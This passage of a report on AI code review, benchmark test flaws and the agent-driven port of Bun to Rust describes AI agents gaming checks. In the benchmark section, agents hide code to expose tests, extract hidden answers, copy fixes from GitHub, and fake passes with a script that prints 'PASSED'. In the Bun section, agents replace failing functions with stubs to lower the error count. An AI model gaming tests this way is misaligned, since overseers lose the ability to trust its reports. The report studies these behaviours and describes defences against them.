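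The volume of AI feedback makes this worse. In the data behind *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026), AI reviewers suggested 88,011 ready-made code edits, compared with 25,673 from people. Pull request authors have to decide which of these deserve attention, which takes time even when none do.

Chowdhury and colleagues also found that, among pull requests written by AI agents, projects merged 45.20% of the 281 that only AI reviewers had commented on and 68.37% of the 1,176 that only people had commented on. Maintainers may not have commented on changes they never wanted, so this difference doesn't show that human review gets changes merged.

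Chowdhury and colleagues blame part of the gap on unhelpful AI comments. They examined 98 pull requests that projects had closed without merging after AI-only review. In 60.2% of them, fewer than a third of the comments contained words associated with serious problems, such as crashes or security flaws. But they didn't calculate the same figure for merged pull requests, which might have attracted just as many unhelpful comments. A short comment can also be useful without containing any of those words.

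*Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (Xu, Medappa and Tunc, 2026) used a design more like that of He and colleagues. It followed 689 open-source maintainers who began using GitHub's Copilot Reviewer and compared them with others who hadn't yet. After adoption, maintainers handled about 10% more pull requests and 14% more review comments on each. Contributions from people jumped in the first month and later fell below the comparison group's, while those from bots kept growing.

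At any given moment, an open pull request from a person was about 4% more likely to merge if Copilot Reviewer had reviewed it, while one from a bot was 21.5% less likely. Most of these bots follow fixed rules, for instance to update a library, so the second figure is weak evidence about AI-written code. Adoption was again voluntary, and maintainers may have been more likely to turn the reviewer on when they expected a busy period, which could itself have affected how quickly pull requests merged.

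Newman and colleagues found something similar inside a company. Developers who used AI for review reported slightly more difficulty keeping up with the volume than those who didn't, probably because people with long queues look for help. But there was no sign that the help had removed the problem. Still, 78% of users said AI had improved the quality of their reviews, while 4% said it had made it worse. AI could well improve each review while the number of changes grows even faster.

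### How often people review AI-written changes

Estimates of how many AI-written changes go without human review vary. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found no recorded review on 61.38% of agent-written pull requests in popular open-source repositories, although a maintainer can read a change without leaving a record. *On Autopilot?* (Gao, Banyongrakkul and colleagues, 2026) found that 79.0% of merged pull requests that people had written with AI had no review or comment from anyone but the author and bots, compared with 19.8% of those written without AI.

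By contrast, *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) reports that the share of merged agent-written changes with no human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to near the baseline of about 14% for human-written changes by early 2026. By that measure, projects trusted agents at first, then came to review their work about as often as human-written changes.

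Much of the disagreement comes from how to count the developer who invoked the agent. If that developer reads and approves the agent's code, this could count as human review or as an author checking their own work. Agarwal and colleagues found that this developer was the only person to examine 40.1% of agent-written changes, and that agents' work gets either more or less independent review than people's, depending on which definition is used.

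The same problem probably explains a strange result in Gao and colleagues' data. When the pull request came from a bot account, only 83 of 4,751 merged changes had no human comment or review. The bot counts as the author of these pull requests, so feedback from the person directing it counts as outside review, though it wouldn't if that person had submitted the agent's code from their own account. Excluding this feedback makes more sense for a gate meant to catch the author's misunderstandings, because the person who wrote the request is likely to read the code with the same assumptions.

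Bodkin and colleagues studied open-source AI projects from 224 organisations. People reviewed about 80% of the changes with no detectable AI use, and the rate for AI-assisted changes was typically about eight percentage points lower. That gap disappeared when the researchers weighted contributors equally, so a few prolific contributors may account for it. Accounts that merged 300 or more changes in a quarter had the lowest review rates, which dropped below 30%. Many of these accounts probably rely on automation, though the study defined them only by volume.

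By June 2026, human review comments per thousand lines of code had also fallen, to 36% of their early-2024 rate on AI-assisted changes and 46% on the others. AI tools may write more lines for the same work, which would lower the rate even if reviewers were just as careful. But the rate fell nearly as much on changes with no detectable AI use. The pressure on reviewers may be affecting everyone's code, or many of those changes may have involved AI that the study couldn't detect.

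### More code than releases

Merging more pull requests doesn't necessarily produce more software that people use. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub and found that successive generations of AI tools raised the number of commits, or saved sets of code edits, by a cumulative 180%. Releases rose far less. Across four app marketplaces, the number of new apps grew moderately, but total usage didn't grow.

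Demirer and colleagues attribute this to steps that still depend on people. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort, which means that one is a poor substitute for the other. In the standard formula for combining two inputs, with equal weight on each and human effort held fixed, doubling AI effort would raise output by about 21%, and even unlimited AI effort would raise it by only 26%. The equal weights are this report's assumption, chosen for illustration.

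Review is only one of the human steps between a commit and a release, along with deciding what to build and preparing it for users. The company that doubled its pull requests got past its review bottleneck partly by letting more changes through without a person reading them. Because He and colleagues had no release records, they could not determine whether the company's customers received twice as much useful software.

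## SWE-bench and the limits of tests as the only judge

The company that doubled its pull requests still had people review about two-thirds of them. SWE-bench, a widely used set of tasks for measuring coding agents, relies on automatic tests alone to decide whether a change is right. Several groups have since checked those results, so SWE-bench offers unusually good evidence of how often tests are wrong when used alone.

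### How SWE-bench scores a fix

*SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) tests agents on 2,294 bug reports and feature requests that 12 open-source Python projects had already resolved. The agent gets the text of the report and the code as it stood before the fix, and submits a patch (a set of edits). The benchmark then runs tests that the agent never sees, taken from the pull request that resolved the report.

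At least one test per task must fail on the old code and pass once the problem is fixed. The other tests, a median of 51, pass on the old code too and show whether the patch has broken anything. A patch counts as correct only if every test passes. About 60% of tasks have just one test that fails on the old code, so a single test often determines whether the agent has solved the reported problem.

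Developers wrote these tests to check one particular fix, which their colleagues could also read. SWE-bench uses the same tests to judge any submitted fix, so the tests can reject correct patches that differ from the original and accept wrong patches that the developers didn't anticipate.

### Correct fixes that fail

In 2024, OpenAI had engineers screen 1,699 SWE-bench problems for unfair tests and unclear descriptions, and it kept 500 of them as SWE-bench Verified. By early 2026, progress had slowed, with the best score rising from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the tests were causing the remaining failures.

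OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 of the 500 problems, chosen because OpenAI's o3 model did not solve them consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and OpenAI concluded that at least 59.4% of those audited had flawed tests that reject correct solutions. The breakdown is slightly less clear-cut, but in 49 problems the tests required details of the original implementation, in 26 they checked for behaviour that the description didn't mention, and the other seven had miscellaneous faults.

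The 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. The audited problems were chosen because models failed them, and unfair tests are one cause of failure, so the sample will contain a higher share of unfair tests than the full benchmark. The audit found 82 flawed problems, or 16% of the 500. We also learn little from it about tests that accept wrong code, because they make problems easier to pass and so less likely to be sampled.

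In one audited problem, the task is to change a tool that draws diagrams of Python programs so that it reads type hints. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, but that name isn't in the description. A patch that does the same job with a differently named function fails before any test of its behaviour can run.

Some models pass such tests anyway because they have seen the answer. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One of them required a parameter named `edit_only`, and the model's reasoning included the detail that the web framework Django had added this parameter around version 4.1. An unfair test can favour a model that remembers the original fix over one that works out an equally good fix.

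OpenAI recommended switching to SWE-bench Pro, a newer benchmark with longer tasks, but withdrew the recommendation in July 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automatic filter flagged 286 of the benchmark's 731 public tasks as possibly broken. A review by AI agents, with a researcher making the final judgement, confirmed 200 of them. Engineers working separately, five to a task, put the number at 249. These counts are 27.4% and 34.1% of the 731 tasks, hence OpenAI's estimate of about 30%. Unlike the 59.4%, this estimate covers the whole public set, although it leaves out any broken tasks that the filter missed.

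Models can pass some broken tasks. The best pass rate on SWE-bench Pro was 80.3%, or about 587 tasks, but even using the lower count of broken tasks, only 531 were sound, so at least 56 of the passes must have come from broken ones. Going by the agents' labels, tests that checked too little could account for about 30 of these. In the others, the model presumably guessed an unstated requirement, remembered the original fix or looked it up.

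Models commonly look up the solution. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) reports that one frontier model copied the original solution from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved. With GitHub blocked, it solved only 237 of those tasks.

Dan and colleagues went through all 731 tasks and repaired or removed 480. This is many more than OpenAI called broken, partly because 247 of the 480 had problems in the grading setup, such as scripts that ran far more tests than the task needed. Another 141 had tests that depended on something the instructions left out. One of these tasks asked for the names of installed Mac applications. When a name was unreadable, two agents used the folder name, `Sample.app`, as instructed, but the test accepted only `Sample`. After an engineer added an instruction to remove the suffix, all five systems that Dan and colleagues compared solved the task, which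 none had solved before.

Claude Opus 5 passes 99.4% of the 642 tasks in the repaired set. The fixes are public, so agents may have memorised some of them, but a score that high suggests that many of the earlier failures were due more to faulty tasks than to a lack of ability.

### Wrong fixes that pass

SWE-bench runs only the test files that the original pull request changed. In *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025) took passing patches from three agents and ran the projects' complete test suites on them. On average, 7.8% of the patches failed. Any team can catch such failures by running all of its tests.

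Wang and colleagues then looked for errors that the complete suites miss. They used a form of differential testing, in which a language model wrote tests that gave different results on the agent's patch and the original fix. The model found such tests for 29.6% of the passing patches. Two programs can handle an unspecified case differently and both be acceptable, so a difference isn't necessarily an error. The researchers examined 77 of the differing patches by hand and judged 28.6% of them certainly wrong. They estimate that about 11% of all passing patches were incorrect.

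One of the wrong patches was for SymPy, a mathematics library that rejects points with imaginary coordinates. Under one setting, it also rejected ordinary points such as (1, 2). The original fix corrected the check, but the agent turned it off under that setting, which allowed imaginary points as well as ordinary ones. The patch passed because none of the benchmark's tests used an imaginary point with that setting on.

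The results of larger recounts depend heavily on who writes the extra tests. *UTBoost* (2025) added AI-written tests to SWE-bench, corrected the code that reads the test results, and found 169 patches that had wrongly passed SWE-bench Verified. Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-ABS*, ran those tests and their own much tougher ones on the same 11,041 passing patches from the 30 top-ranked agents. The UTBoost tests rejected 105 patches, or about 1%, while the tougher tests rejected 2,184, or 19.8%. The leading agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, and it dropped to fifth place.

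The tougher tests can also reject valid patches. Yu and colleagues read the new tests for all 500 tasks and found that those for 53 tasks required details of the original fix. They corrected these tests before producing the final figures. Leaving out the 53 tasks still gives 1,683 rejected patches, so they don't explain most of the result. Yu and colleagues describe 53 out of 500 as a false-negative rate of 10.6%, but *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) points out that this is the share of tasks with a problematic new test, not the share of valid patches that the tests reject. Nobody has published the second figure, so the true number of wrong patches could be well below 2,184.

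A project may also reject a patch that behaves correctly. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, asked four maintainers of three SWE-bench Verified projects to review 296 AI-written patches for 95 tasks. The maintainers weren't told which patches came from people. They could reject a patch for failing to fix the problem, for breaking other code or for poor quality, such as needless length or ignoring the project's conventions.

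Even experienced maintainers disagree about what to merge. When METR slipped in 47 human-written fixes that the projects had merged, the maintainers accepted only 68%. METR therefore divided the models' acceptance rates by 0.68, so a rate of 34% would become 50%. After this adjustment, the maintainers would still have rejected about half of the patches that passed the tests.

This comparison is demanding for the agents because they had only one attempt and, unlike human contributors, could not respond to comments. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, and later models may do better. But METR told the maintainers to ignore missing tests, which helped the agents.

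METR also had maintainers review 31 patches that had failed the tests, and they found a valid patch for only one of 27 issues. This doesn't necessarily contradict OpenAI's audit, because one in 27 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 19%, and METR didn't pick these patches at random.

### Measuring a test suite

A common way to judge a test suite is line coverage, the share of the program's lines that run during the tests. It shows which lines the tests never run, but a line can run without any test checking its result, or run only on inputs where a fault in it makes no difference.

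Suppose the shop from the earlier example drops its rule about never lowering the bill, and decides that orders of $50 or more ship free. An agent writes this function:

```python
def shipping(subtotal):
    if subtotal > 50:
        return 0
    return 4.99
```

It should say `>= 50`, because an order of exactly $50.00 ought to ship free. The test suite checks that a $20 order pays $4.99 for shipping and that an $80 order pays nothing. Both tests pass, and together they run every line and take both branches, so coverage is 100%. They still miss the bug because neither one tries an order of exactly $50.00.

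Mutation testing measures how well a test suite detects faults. A tool makes copies of the program, called mutants, each with one small fault, and runs the tests on every copy. If a test fails, the suite has detected that mutant's fault; otherwise, the mutant survives.

| Planted change | $20 order (expected: 4.99) | $80 order (expected: 0) | Detected? |
|---|---|---|---|
| `> 50` becomes `< 50` | 0 | 4.99 | Yes |
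| `return 0` becomes `return 1` | 4.99 | 1 | Yes |
| `return 4.99` becomes `return 5.99` | 5.99 | 0 | Yes |
| `> 50` becomes `> 51` | 4.99 | 0 | No |
| `> 50` becomes `>= 50` | 4.99 | 0 | No |

The suite detects three of the five changes, a mutation score of 60%. The two survivors show that no test covers orders near $50. The last "fault" is actually the correct program, and the suite passes both it and the agent's incorrect version. A developer who sees it survive has to ask whether a $50.00 order ships free. If the developer adds a test that expects 0 for that order, the agent's function fails it, which exposes the bug.

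A perfect mutation score doesn't show that the program is right. Suppose the developer, or an AI model reading the faulty code, had instead added two tests, one expecting $4.99 for a $50.00 order and one expecting free shipping for a $51.00 order. The first would have caught the `>= 50` mutant and the second the `> 51` mutant, so the score would have risen to 100% with the bug still in place. Mutation testing measures how sensitive the tests are to changes in the code, but someone still has to know what results the tests should expect.

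Some mutants behave exactly like the original program, so no test can detect them, and somebody has to recognise them as harmless. Running the whole suite once per mutant is slow. Small edits to existing code also seldom resemble the most awkward kind of bug, a case the author forgot to handle.

Yu and colleagues dealt with this last problem by having a language model write whole patches that were plausible but wrong. When such a patch passed the tests, the model wrote a new test to catch it. This let them compare the method with coverage on real tasks. Their first batch of AI-written tests exposed wrong patches on 190 of the 500 tasks. Adding tests for uncovered lines raised this to 198, and adding tests aimed at the wrong patches raised it to 251.

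In one Django task, the code had to pass a database password to another program as text. The original test used only a password that was already text, so 25 patches passed without converting other types of value. A test with a numeric password catches them. The original test did run the line that needed the conversion, so measuring coverage wouldn't have revealed the gap.

A suite needs a similar check for false alarms, which are correct patches that its tests reject. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) audits 2,265 tasks from SWE-Gym, a collection for training agents. It counts a test as too strict only if an AI agent has written a different patch that follows the task description and the tests have rejected it. Deciding whether that patch is a reasonable reading of the description still takes judgement, which the audit also leaves to AI models. A team could do the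 same with its own suite by keeping a few known good solutions that differ from the one in production and checking that the tests accept them.

### Tests written by AI

The recounts show that current models can write tests that find errors human-written tests missed. Yu and colleagues used GPT-5, which cost about $5 for each task where the new tests exposed a wrong patch. On a sample of 50 tasks, tests written by the open model GLM-4.7 exposed wrong patches on 31, the same number as GPT-5's tests, but lowered the agents' scores somewhat less.

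But the model had the original human fix, which most teams don't have when an agent submits a new feature. It could run each new test against code that was known to work and discard tests that failed. A model without such a fix has to work out the expected results from the request or from the agent's own code, and if it uses the agent's code, it may write the agent's mistakes into the tests. The reference fix also led the model to write unfair tests on those 53 tasks.

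Mutation testing could make AI-written tests safer by turning gaps in the tests into short questions for a person. For example, a shopkeeper can answer "Should an order of exactly $50.00 ship free?" in a few seconds. The model can then write the test, because a person has supplied the expected result.

Running tests seems to help agents too. Dan and colleagues compared three open-weight models and found that, adjusting for run length, the odds of success were about twice as high when the agent tested its code after its last edit. Some of this difference may be because agents close to a solution are more likely to reach a final round of testing.

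### When an agent can game the score

An agent can also pass the tests without doing the task, which can greatly change a measurement. METR (2026) found this when it estimated the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that it completes half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same setup. In one task it hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests, and in another it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

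| How METR treats attempts with cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leaves them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, although all three come from the same model on the same tasks. METR doesn't consider any of them robust. Counting every cheat as a failure may be too harsh, since the model might have solved some of those tasks without cheating, and excluding the attempts where it cheated removes most of the evidence about long tasks. Detecting cheats afterward therefore can't show what the model would have scored without cheating.

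Dan and colleagues found that preventing cheating also depends partly on where the tests run. The original SWE-bench Pro graded each patch in the environment the agent had just used. They showed that an agent could get full marks without fixing anything by replacing the Python program with a script that printed "PASSED". Some real agents that couldn't download a software library forged a copy of it outside their patch. Dan and colleagues now apply only the patch to a clean copy of the project and run the tests there, so patches that rely on forged libraries fail.

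### What carries over to a production gate

The same protections against cheating apply to a team's own tests. The team should run them on a clean copy that the agent has never touched, take them from a version the agent can't edit, and have a person read any change to them. It could also hide some tests from the agent, because passing a test the agent hasn't seen is stronger evidence than passing one it has retried against in a light loop.

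When an unfair test on a benchmark rejects correct code, the false alarm lowers the score in every run until someone repairs the task. In a company, a developer can correct the test or clarify the request, though this takes some time. But if nobody checks the failure, an agent may keep changing correct code until it satisfies the faulty test, introducing a defect.

Production teams can check old behaviour more easily than new behaviour. When a change should leave behaviour unchanged, as in the port of Bun to Rust, a large existing test suite can do much of the checking. For new features, SWE-bench uses tests that a developer wrote alongside a fix the project accepted. A production team usually has no such tests until somebody writes them, and often the same agent writes both the feature and its tests.

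The error rates apply least well to other settings. Of the leading agent's 500 patches, the original tests rejected 106 and accepted 394, and the tougher tests rejected 83 of those 394. If all these rejections were correct, the original tests caught 106 of 189 wrong patches, which makes the catch rate *d* in the cost rule 56%. The rate would be lower if some of the 106 were sound patches that failed an unfair test, and higher if some of the 83 were.

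With those figures, 21% of the patches that passed were wrong. But this share depends on how often the agent errs as well as on the tests. If an agent got only 10% of its changes wrong and the tests still caught 56% of the errors, about 4.7% of the passing changes would be wrong. A team whose agent errs more often, or whose tests are thinner than those of these popular Python projects, could have a higher share of wrong passing changes than the benchmark. A team could estimate its own share by having people closely review a random sample of passing changes.

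## The port of Bun to Rust, checked by an existing test suite

In May 2026, AI agents translated Bun from Zig to Rust in 11 days, and an existing test suite did much of the checking. Bun runs JavaScript programs outside the browser, installs the packages they depend on and runs their tests. People download it more than 22 million times a month. The old version was 535,496 lines of Zig, a language in which programmers manage memory by hand. Rust's compiler rejects many memory errors.

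The fullest account is *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026), by Bun's creator, who directed the port. He and his team work at Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025. A pre-release version of Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 did much of the work. The figures are Sumner's own, and Anthropic benefits if they impress people. But the code is public, so outsiders have been able to check some of his claims.

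Memory bugs were the reason for the port. Bun mixes JavaScript, which frees memory automatically, with Zig, which doesn't, so its developers had to work out when to free each piece of memory and free it exactly once. Freeing it too early can crash the program, and forgetting to free it leaks memory. Ordinary Rust code frees memory automatically, and code that uses memory after freeing it doesn't compile. Sumner estimates that a port by hand would have taken three engineers a year, with no bug fixes or new features in the meantime. He thinks the realistic alternative was to stay with Zig and keep fixing the bugs one at a time.

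### From a porting guide to passing tests

Sumner first spent about three hours with Claude working out how common Zig patterns should look in Rust. Claude wrote up the results as a porting guide, which is 600 lines long according to Gergely Orosz's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* Agents then went through every field of every data structure and recorded how long its memory had to stay valid, because Rust needs this information and the Zig code didn't state it. Other agents reviewed both documents, and Sumner read them himself. This was a good use of his time because a mistake in either one could have spread to all 1,448 files.

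Sumner then tried the process on three files. For each file, one agent, the implementer, wrote the Rust version. Two more reviewed it adversarially, checking it against the Zig original and the guide for reasons it was wrong. A fourth agent, the fixer, applied the reviewers' suggestions. Sumner then ran the same loop on every file. The whole port used about 50 workflows, which are scripted loops in Claude Code that hand out tasks to many agents. At the peak, 64 agents were writing about 1,300 lines a minute.

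None of this code worked at first. Sumner had banned the agents from running the compiler or any other slow command while they translated. *Anthropic RUSTed the BUN*, an outsider's analysis of the commit history, found a median gap of nine seconds between commits, whereas compiling takes minutes.

When the compiler ran on the reorganised code, it reported about 16,000 errors, and Sumner used the list as a work queue. A script checked each of the new Bun's roughly 100 crates (units that Rust compiles separately), saved the errors to a file and divided them among the agents. One agent fixed errors, two reviewed the fixes and another applied the reviewers' suggestions. Orosz reports that the agents worked through the queue from midnight until 11:30 in the morning, partly while the team slept.

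Compiler errors suit this arrangement because each one points to a place in the code, and rerunning the compiler shows whether it has been fixed. Running the check once per round instead of after every edit also means that one run covers many fixes, as with the batches described earlier. But an empty queue shows only that the code follows the language's rules.

The agents next got the program to start, then to run its subcommands, then to run tests. They took about 100 random test files at a time, split them among four copies of the codebase, and put each failure through the same loop of fixing and review. The suite then ran on the team's build servers, which cover six combinations of operating system and processor. Within two days, the number of failing test files fell from 972 to 23. The full suite passed on Linux a day and a half later, and on May 14 a build passed on all six platforms.

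### What the adversarial reviewers added

The reviewers were also Claude, but in separate sessions. In one case Sumner describes, the reviewer saw only the changed code, not the implementer's reasoning, and was told to assume the code was wrong.

The code closed a pipe, a channel that carries a program's output. Bun calls a C library to close the pipe, and the library finishes slightly later and then frees the pipe's memory. The Rust version passed the pipe to the library but kept ownership of the memory, so Rust freed it as soon as that block of code ended. The library would then have used the freed memory and freed it again. The code compiled because Rust's compiler can't check what a C library will do with an address. The reviewer found the fault, and the fix was to make Rust give up ownership of the memory.

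In Song's experiment, a second review by the same model added very little, so two Claude reviewers may have been worth little more than one. But reviewers of a port have an advantage, because they can compare the new code with the original instead of judging it against a request they might misread. Sumner says the reviewers caught many bugs and shows three of them. He doesn't say how many they missed or how often they rejected sound code, so we can't tell how much they contributed compared with the compiler and the tests.

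### Why one suite could judge both versions

Bun's tests are written in TypeScript, a form of JavaScript, and they run on Bun as a customer's program would. They don't depend on the language Bun is written in, so the same tests could check both the Zig and Rust versions. If the tests had been Zig code that called Bun's internal functions, the agents would have had to translate them too, and could have made the same mistake in a function and its test.

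The suite was also large, with 60,624 tests on Linux that made 1.39 million individual checks. Developers had set the expected results before the port, so the agents could not base those results on their own misunderstandings.

The Rust version was supposed to behave like the Zig version, so when the tests didn't cover an unusual input, an agent could look up what the Zig code did with it. *Anthropic RUSTed the BUN* lists several branches for finding and repairing differences between the two. Copying the old behaviour also copies its bugs, and the port kept at least one off-by-one error from the Zig code. The agents had to check speed separately, so they kept a branch for repairing benchmark results and merged it 19 times.

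Sumner says the port skipped or deleted no tests, and that he checked by hand that the tests were running. Techzine's *Bun zet verrassende stap van Zig naar Rust*, a Dutch news article, reports critics' claims that the port altered some tests so that the Rust version would pass. Both could be true. For example, one test gave Bun a configuration file nested 25,000 levels deep and expected an error, because the old parser ran out of stack space (working memory for nested calls). The Rust parser needs less stack space, so it read the file and failed the test. Sumner doesn't say how the team resolved this, but testing with a deeper file would be a fair edit. A person should read that edit, as with any change an agent makes to its own tests.

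### Correcting the process

About two minutes into the full run, agents began interfering with each other's work because they were sharing one copy of the codebase. One ran a command that sets aside all unsaved changes, including other agents' changes, and another ran a command that discards them. Sumner had Claude edit the workflow's instructions to ban such commands, then split the work across four copies.

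During the compiler stage, Sumner asked for every crate to compile, and agents achieved this by replacing functions that had errors with stubs, which compile but don't do the work. Each stub lowered the error count, so this looked like progress. The agents also wrote long comments defending their workarounds. Sumner told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph-long comment to justify it. He reports that the agents stopped doing this within a few hours.

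Instructions weren't always enough. Some tests write gigabytes to disk or start about 10,000 processes, so Sumner had the operating system limit each run's memory and processor time. The machine still ran out of disk space and crashed several times.

Correcting the process makes sense when the same mistake could recur in hundreds of files, but a corrected instruction doesn't remove mistakes already in the code. At least one placeholder survived in the port. Bun stores long filenames in blocks, and the port set the block size to 64, where the Zig version used 2,048 or more. A comment described the number as a stand-in. The smaller blocks cut the limit from 8.4 million filenames to 270,272, and some real projects exceeded the new limit. The code compiled and passed the test suite, and either the reviewers missed the placeholder or nobody acted on their advice. Searching for comments like this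 one before the merge would have been an easy extra gate.

### The merge gate and the release gate

On May 5, after people noticed the porting guide on GitHub, Sumner wrote that there was "a very high chance all this code gets thrown out completely", according to wesl.pages.dev's *Opinion on Bun's RIIR* (2026). He merged the port nine days later.

Sumner required every test to pass on all six platforms before merging, and he also tried some commands himself. He says he was then confident enough to commit to Rust but not to release it. The merge made it harder for the team to go back, because later changes would build on the Rust code. It didn't affect ordinary users, because the latest stable version was still the Zig one from May 12.

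After the merge, the team ran 11 rounds of automated security review and dealt with the findings. It also set up continuous fuzzing of all Bun's parsers, the parts that read code and data files. By early July, the fuzzer had run them 100 billion times, which led to about 15 pull requests with fixes that Claude wrote and people reviewed. Users could try the Rust version in a canary build, a preview released before the stable version.

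The largest trial was in Claude Code, which Sumner says has run on the Rust version since June 17. The blogger Willison (2026) supports this claim, having found an unreleased Bun version number and the names of 563 Rust source files in his own copy. Sumner reports that Claude Code started 10% faster on Linux and that otherwise hardly anyone noticed the change. This is good evidence about the parts of Bun that Claude Code uses, but not about the rest. Unlike people who installed the canary build, Claude Code's users hadn't chosen to take part in a trial.

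The stable release came on August 20, 14 weeks after the merge, according to *Bun 1.4* (jarred, ciro and colleagues, 2026). In *Bun 1.4 Rust rewrite is not looking good*, the developer Piirainen lists missed release dates, starting with July 7. New features probably account for some of the delay. But by Orosz's count the agents translated the code in only about two days, so most of the time between the first commit and the stable release came after the translation.

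### The cost, and what the suite missed

At Anthropic's list prices, the port cost about $165,000 up to the merge, or roughly 31 cents per line of Zig. That excludes the security reviews, fuzzing and repairs that followed, as well as Sumner's time, though he spent most of the 11 days watching the workflows. Orosz quotes the developer Mitchell Hashimoto, who calls the price "an incredible deal" because no engineer on that salary could have done as much in 11 days.

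By July 8, the team knew of 19 regressions (things that worked in the Zig version but broke in the Rust one) and had fixed them all. That is one for every 28,000 lines of Zig. But most Bun users had not yet run the Rust version, so there may be many undiscovered faults.

Sumner says most of the regressions came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. One involved an assertion, a statement that stops the program if a condition is false. Zig's `assert` is an ordinary function, so the program evaluates the condition in every build. Rust's `debug_assert!` works only in debug builds, which developers use during development. In the release build that users get, the compiler removes the whole statement, including any work the condition does.

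In Bun's development server, one assertion called a function that adds a file to the system for reloading edited code, then checked the position that the function returned. In simplified form:

```rust
// As ported: a release build never calls insert_stale
debug_assert!(graph.insert_stale(file) == expected);

// Safe: every build calls it, and a debug build checks the result
let index = graph.insert_stale(file);
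debug_assert!(index == expected);
```

In release builds the file was never added, and live reloading broke in some projects that use React, a library for building web pages. Debug builds didn't have this fault, so no test run on one could reveal it. A test on a release build could, but only if it reloaded a file in the right kind of React project at the right moment. The compiler accepted the code because it is valid Rust. Reviewers were looking for differences from the Zig code, and here the two versions looked almost identical.

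Other regressions appeared only with unusual inputs. For example, UTF-16 encodes text in pairs of bytes, and when a text had an odd number of bytes, the Zig version ignored the last byte but the Rust version crashed. Differential testing on generated files might well have caught this, since the team still had the Zig version to compare against.

### Faults since the stable release

*Bun v1.4.1* (jarred, 2026), the release notes of September 4, labels at least five of the faults it fixes as regressions in 1.4.0. One made programs exit before a network connection opened. Another stopped a standard function from deleting folders, which affected a widely used database package. A third stopped Bun on Macs from finding some addresses that a company's private network provides.

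It is unclear from the notes whether the port caused these faults. Version 1.4.0 also included many new features and made Bun pass 1,517 more tests from Node.js, the older runtime it aims to replace, and any of that work could have broken something. If the team had released the port by itself first, each fault would have been easier to trace. There seems to be no public count of defects that the port caused in released versions.

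The port also fixed some bugs. In July, Sumner counted 128 bugs in the last Zig version that the coming release would fix. One leaked about 3 MB each time a program called Bun's build function. After 2,000 builds in one process, the Zig version used 6.7 GB of memory and the Rust version used 0.6 GB. The reduction is partly due to better tools for detecting leaks, not just the change of language.

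The team has since described stricter checks on another port. Bun 1.4.3, released on October 10, includes a TypeScript type checker ported from Microsoft's. The port passes all 51,210 official conformance checks, but Sumner (2026) writes in *Bun v1.4.3* that such tests "aren't enough" for a program this complex. The team therefore deliberately misconfigured 72 popular projects and required both type checkers to report errors with the same file, line, column and error code. This differential testing covers messy inputs that a conformance suite may leave out.

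### The critics' case

Kelley (2026), in *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite*, asks why anyone should trust the test suite to check a million new lines when it had missed so many bugs in the old ones. Kelley created Zig and had fallen out with Sumner, so he isn't a neutral judge, but it's a fair question. Part of the answer is that the suite had the easier job of showing that Bun's behaviour hadn't changed, and an old bug that survives the port leaves users no worse off. But a suite that missed memory errors in Zig would probably miss new ones in Rust too, so protection against those depends largely on the compiler.

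That protection has gaps because code inside a block marked `unsafe` can do things the compiler can't check, such as reading from a raw memory address. In July, Bun had about 13,000 `unsafe` keywords, covering around 27,000 of its 780,000 lines of Rust, or less than 4%. Piirainen takes the number of these blocks as a sign that the port didn't deliver the memory safety it was meant to provide.

But 78% of the `unsafe` blocks were a single line, either a pointer that came from C++ or one call into a C library, according to Sumner's July account, and he expected the total to fall. The old Zig code carried similar risks, but Zig has no `unsafe` keyword to mark them. *From C to Idiomatic Rust* (2026), a study of AI translation, counts specific risky operations, such as arithmetic on raw pointers. It leaves out raw counts of `unsafe` because good refactoring often replaces one unsafe function with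 several small unsafe blocks. A similar count for Bun would be more useful than the 4% figure, which can also understate the risk because a mistake in safe code can break an assumption that an unsafe line relies on.

The day after the merge, someone reported that the new code failed a check by Miri, a tool that detects undefined behaviour in Rust programs. wesl.pages.dev argues that merging without running Miri suggests the team didn't yet know Rust's tools well. Sumner says Miri now runs on a growing part of the code.

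Kelley also calls the code unreviewed. Sumner says that two AI reviewers checked every line and that he read a lot of the code himself beside the Zig original. But the port added 1,009,272 lines, and at 500 lines an hour, which is probably generous, one person would need about 2,000 hours, or a full working year, to read them. So people can't have read most of the port before it merged. AkitaOnRails' *The Bun in Rust Response Andrew Kelly Should Have Written* (2026) defends the port as serious engineering, citing the guide, the trial run, the reviewers and the full test suite. This evidence is a good answer to the charge of carelessness, but it doesn't show how many faults a human reader would have found.

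Sumner argues that anyone who understood the Zig code can understand the Rust code, because it has the same structure. That structure makes the code less natural to experienced Rust programmers, and the team plans to rewrite it gradually. Kelley notes that Sumner doesn't report how long the new version takes to compile. Zig's own compiler, about the size of the old Bun, builds from scratch in 16 seconds and rebuilds in 90 milliseconds after an edit. If Bun now builds much more slowly, every later light loop will be slower too.

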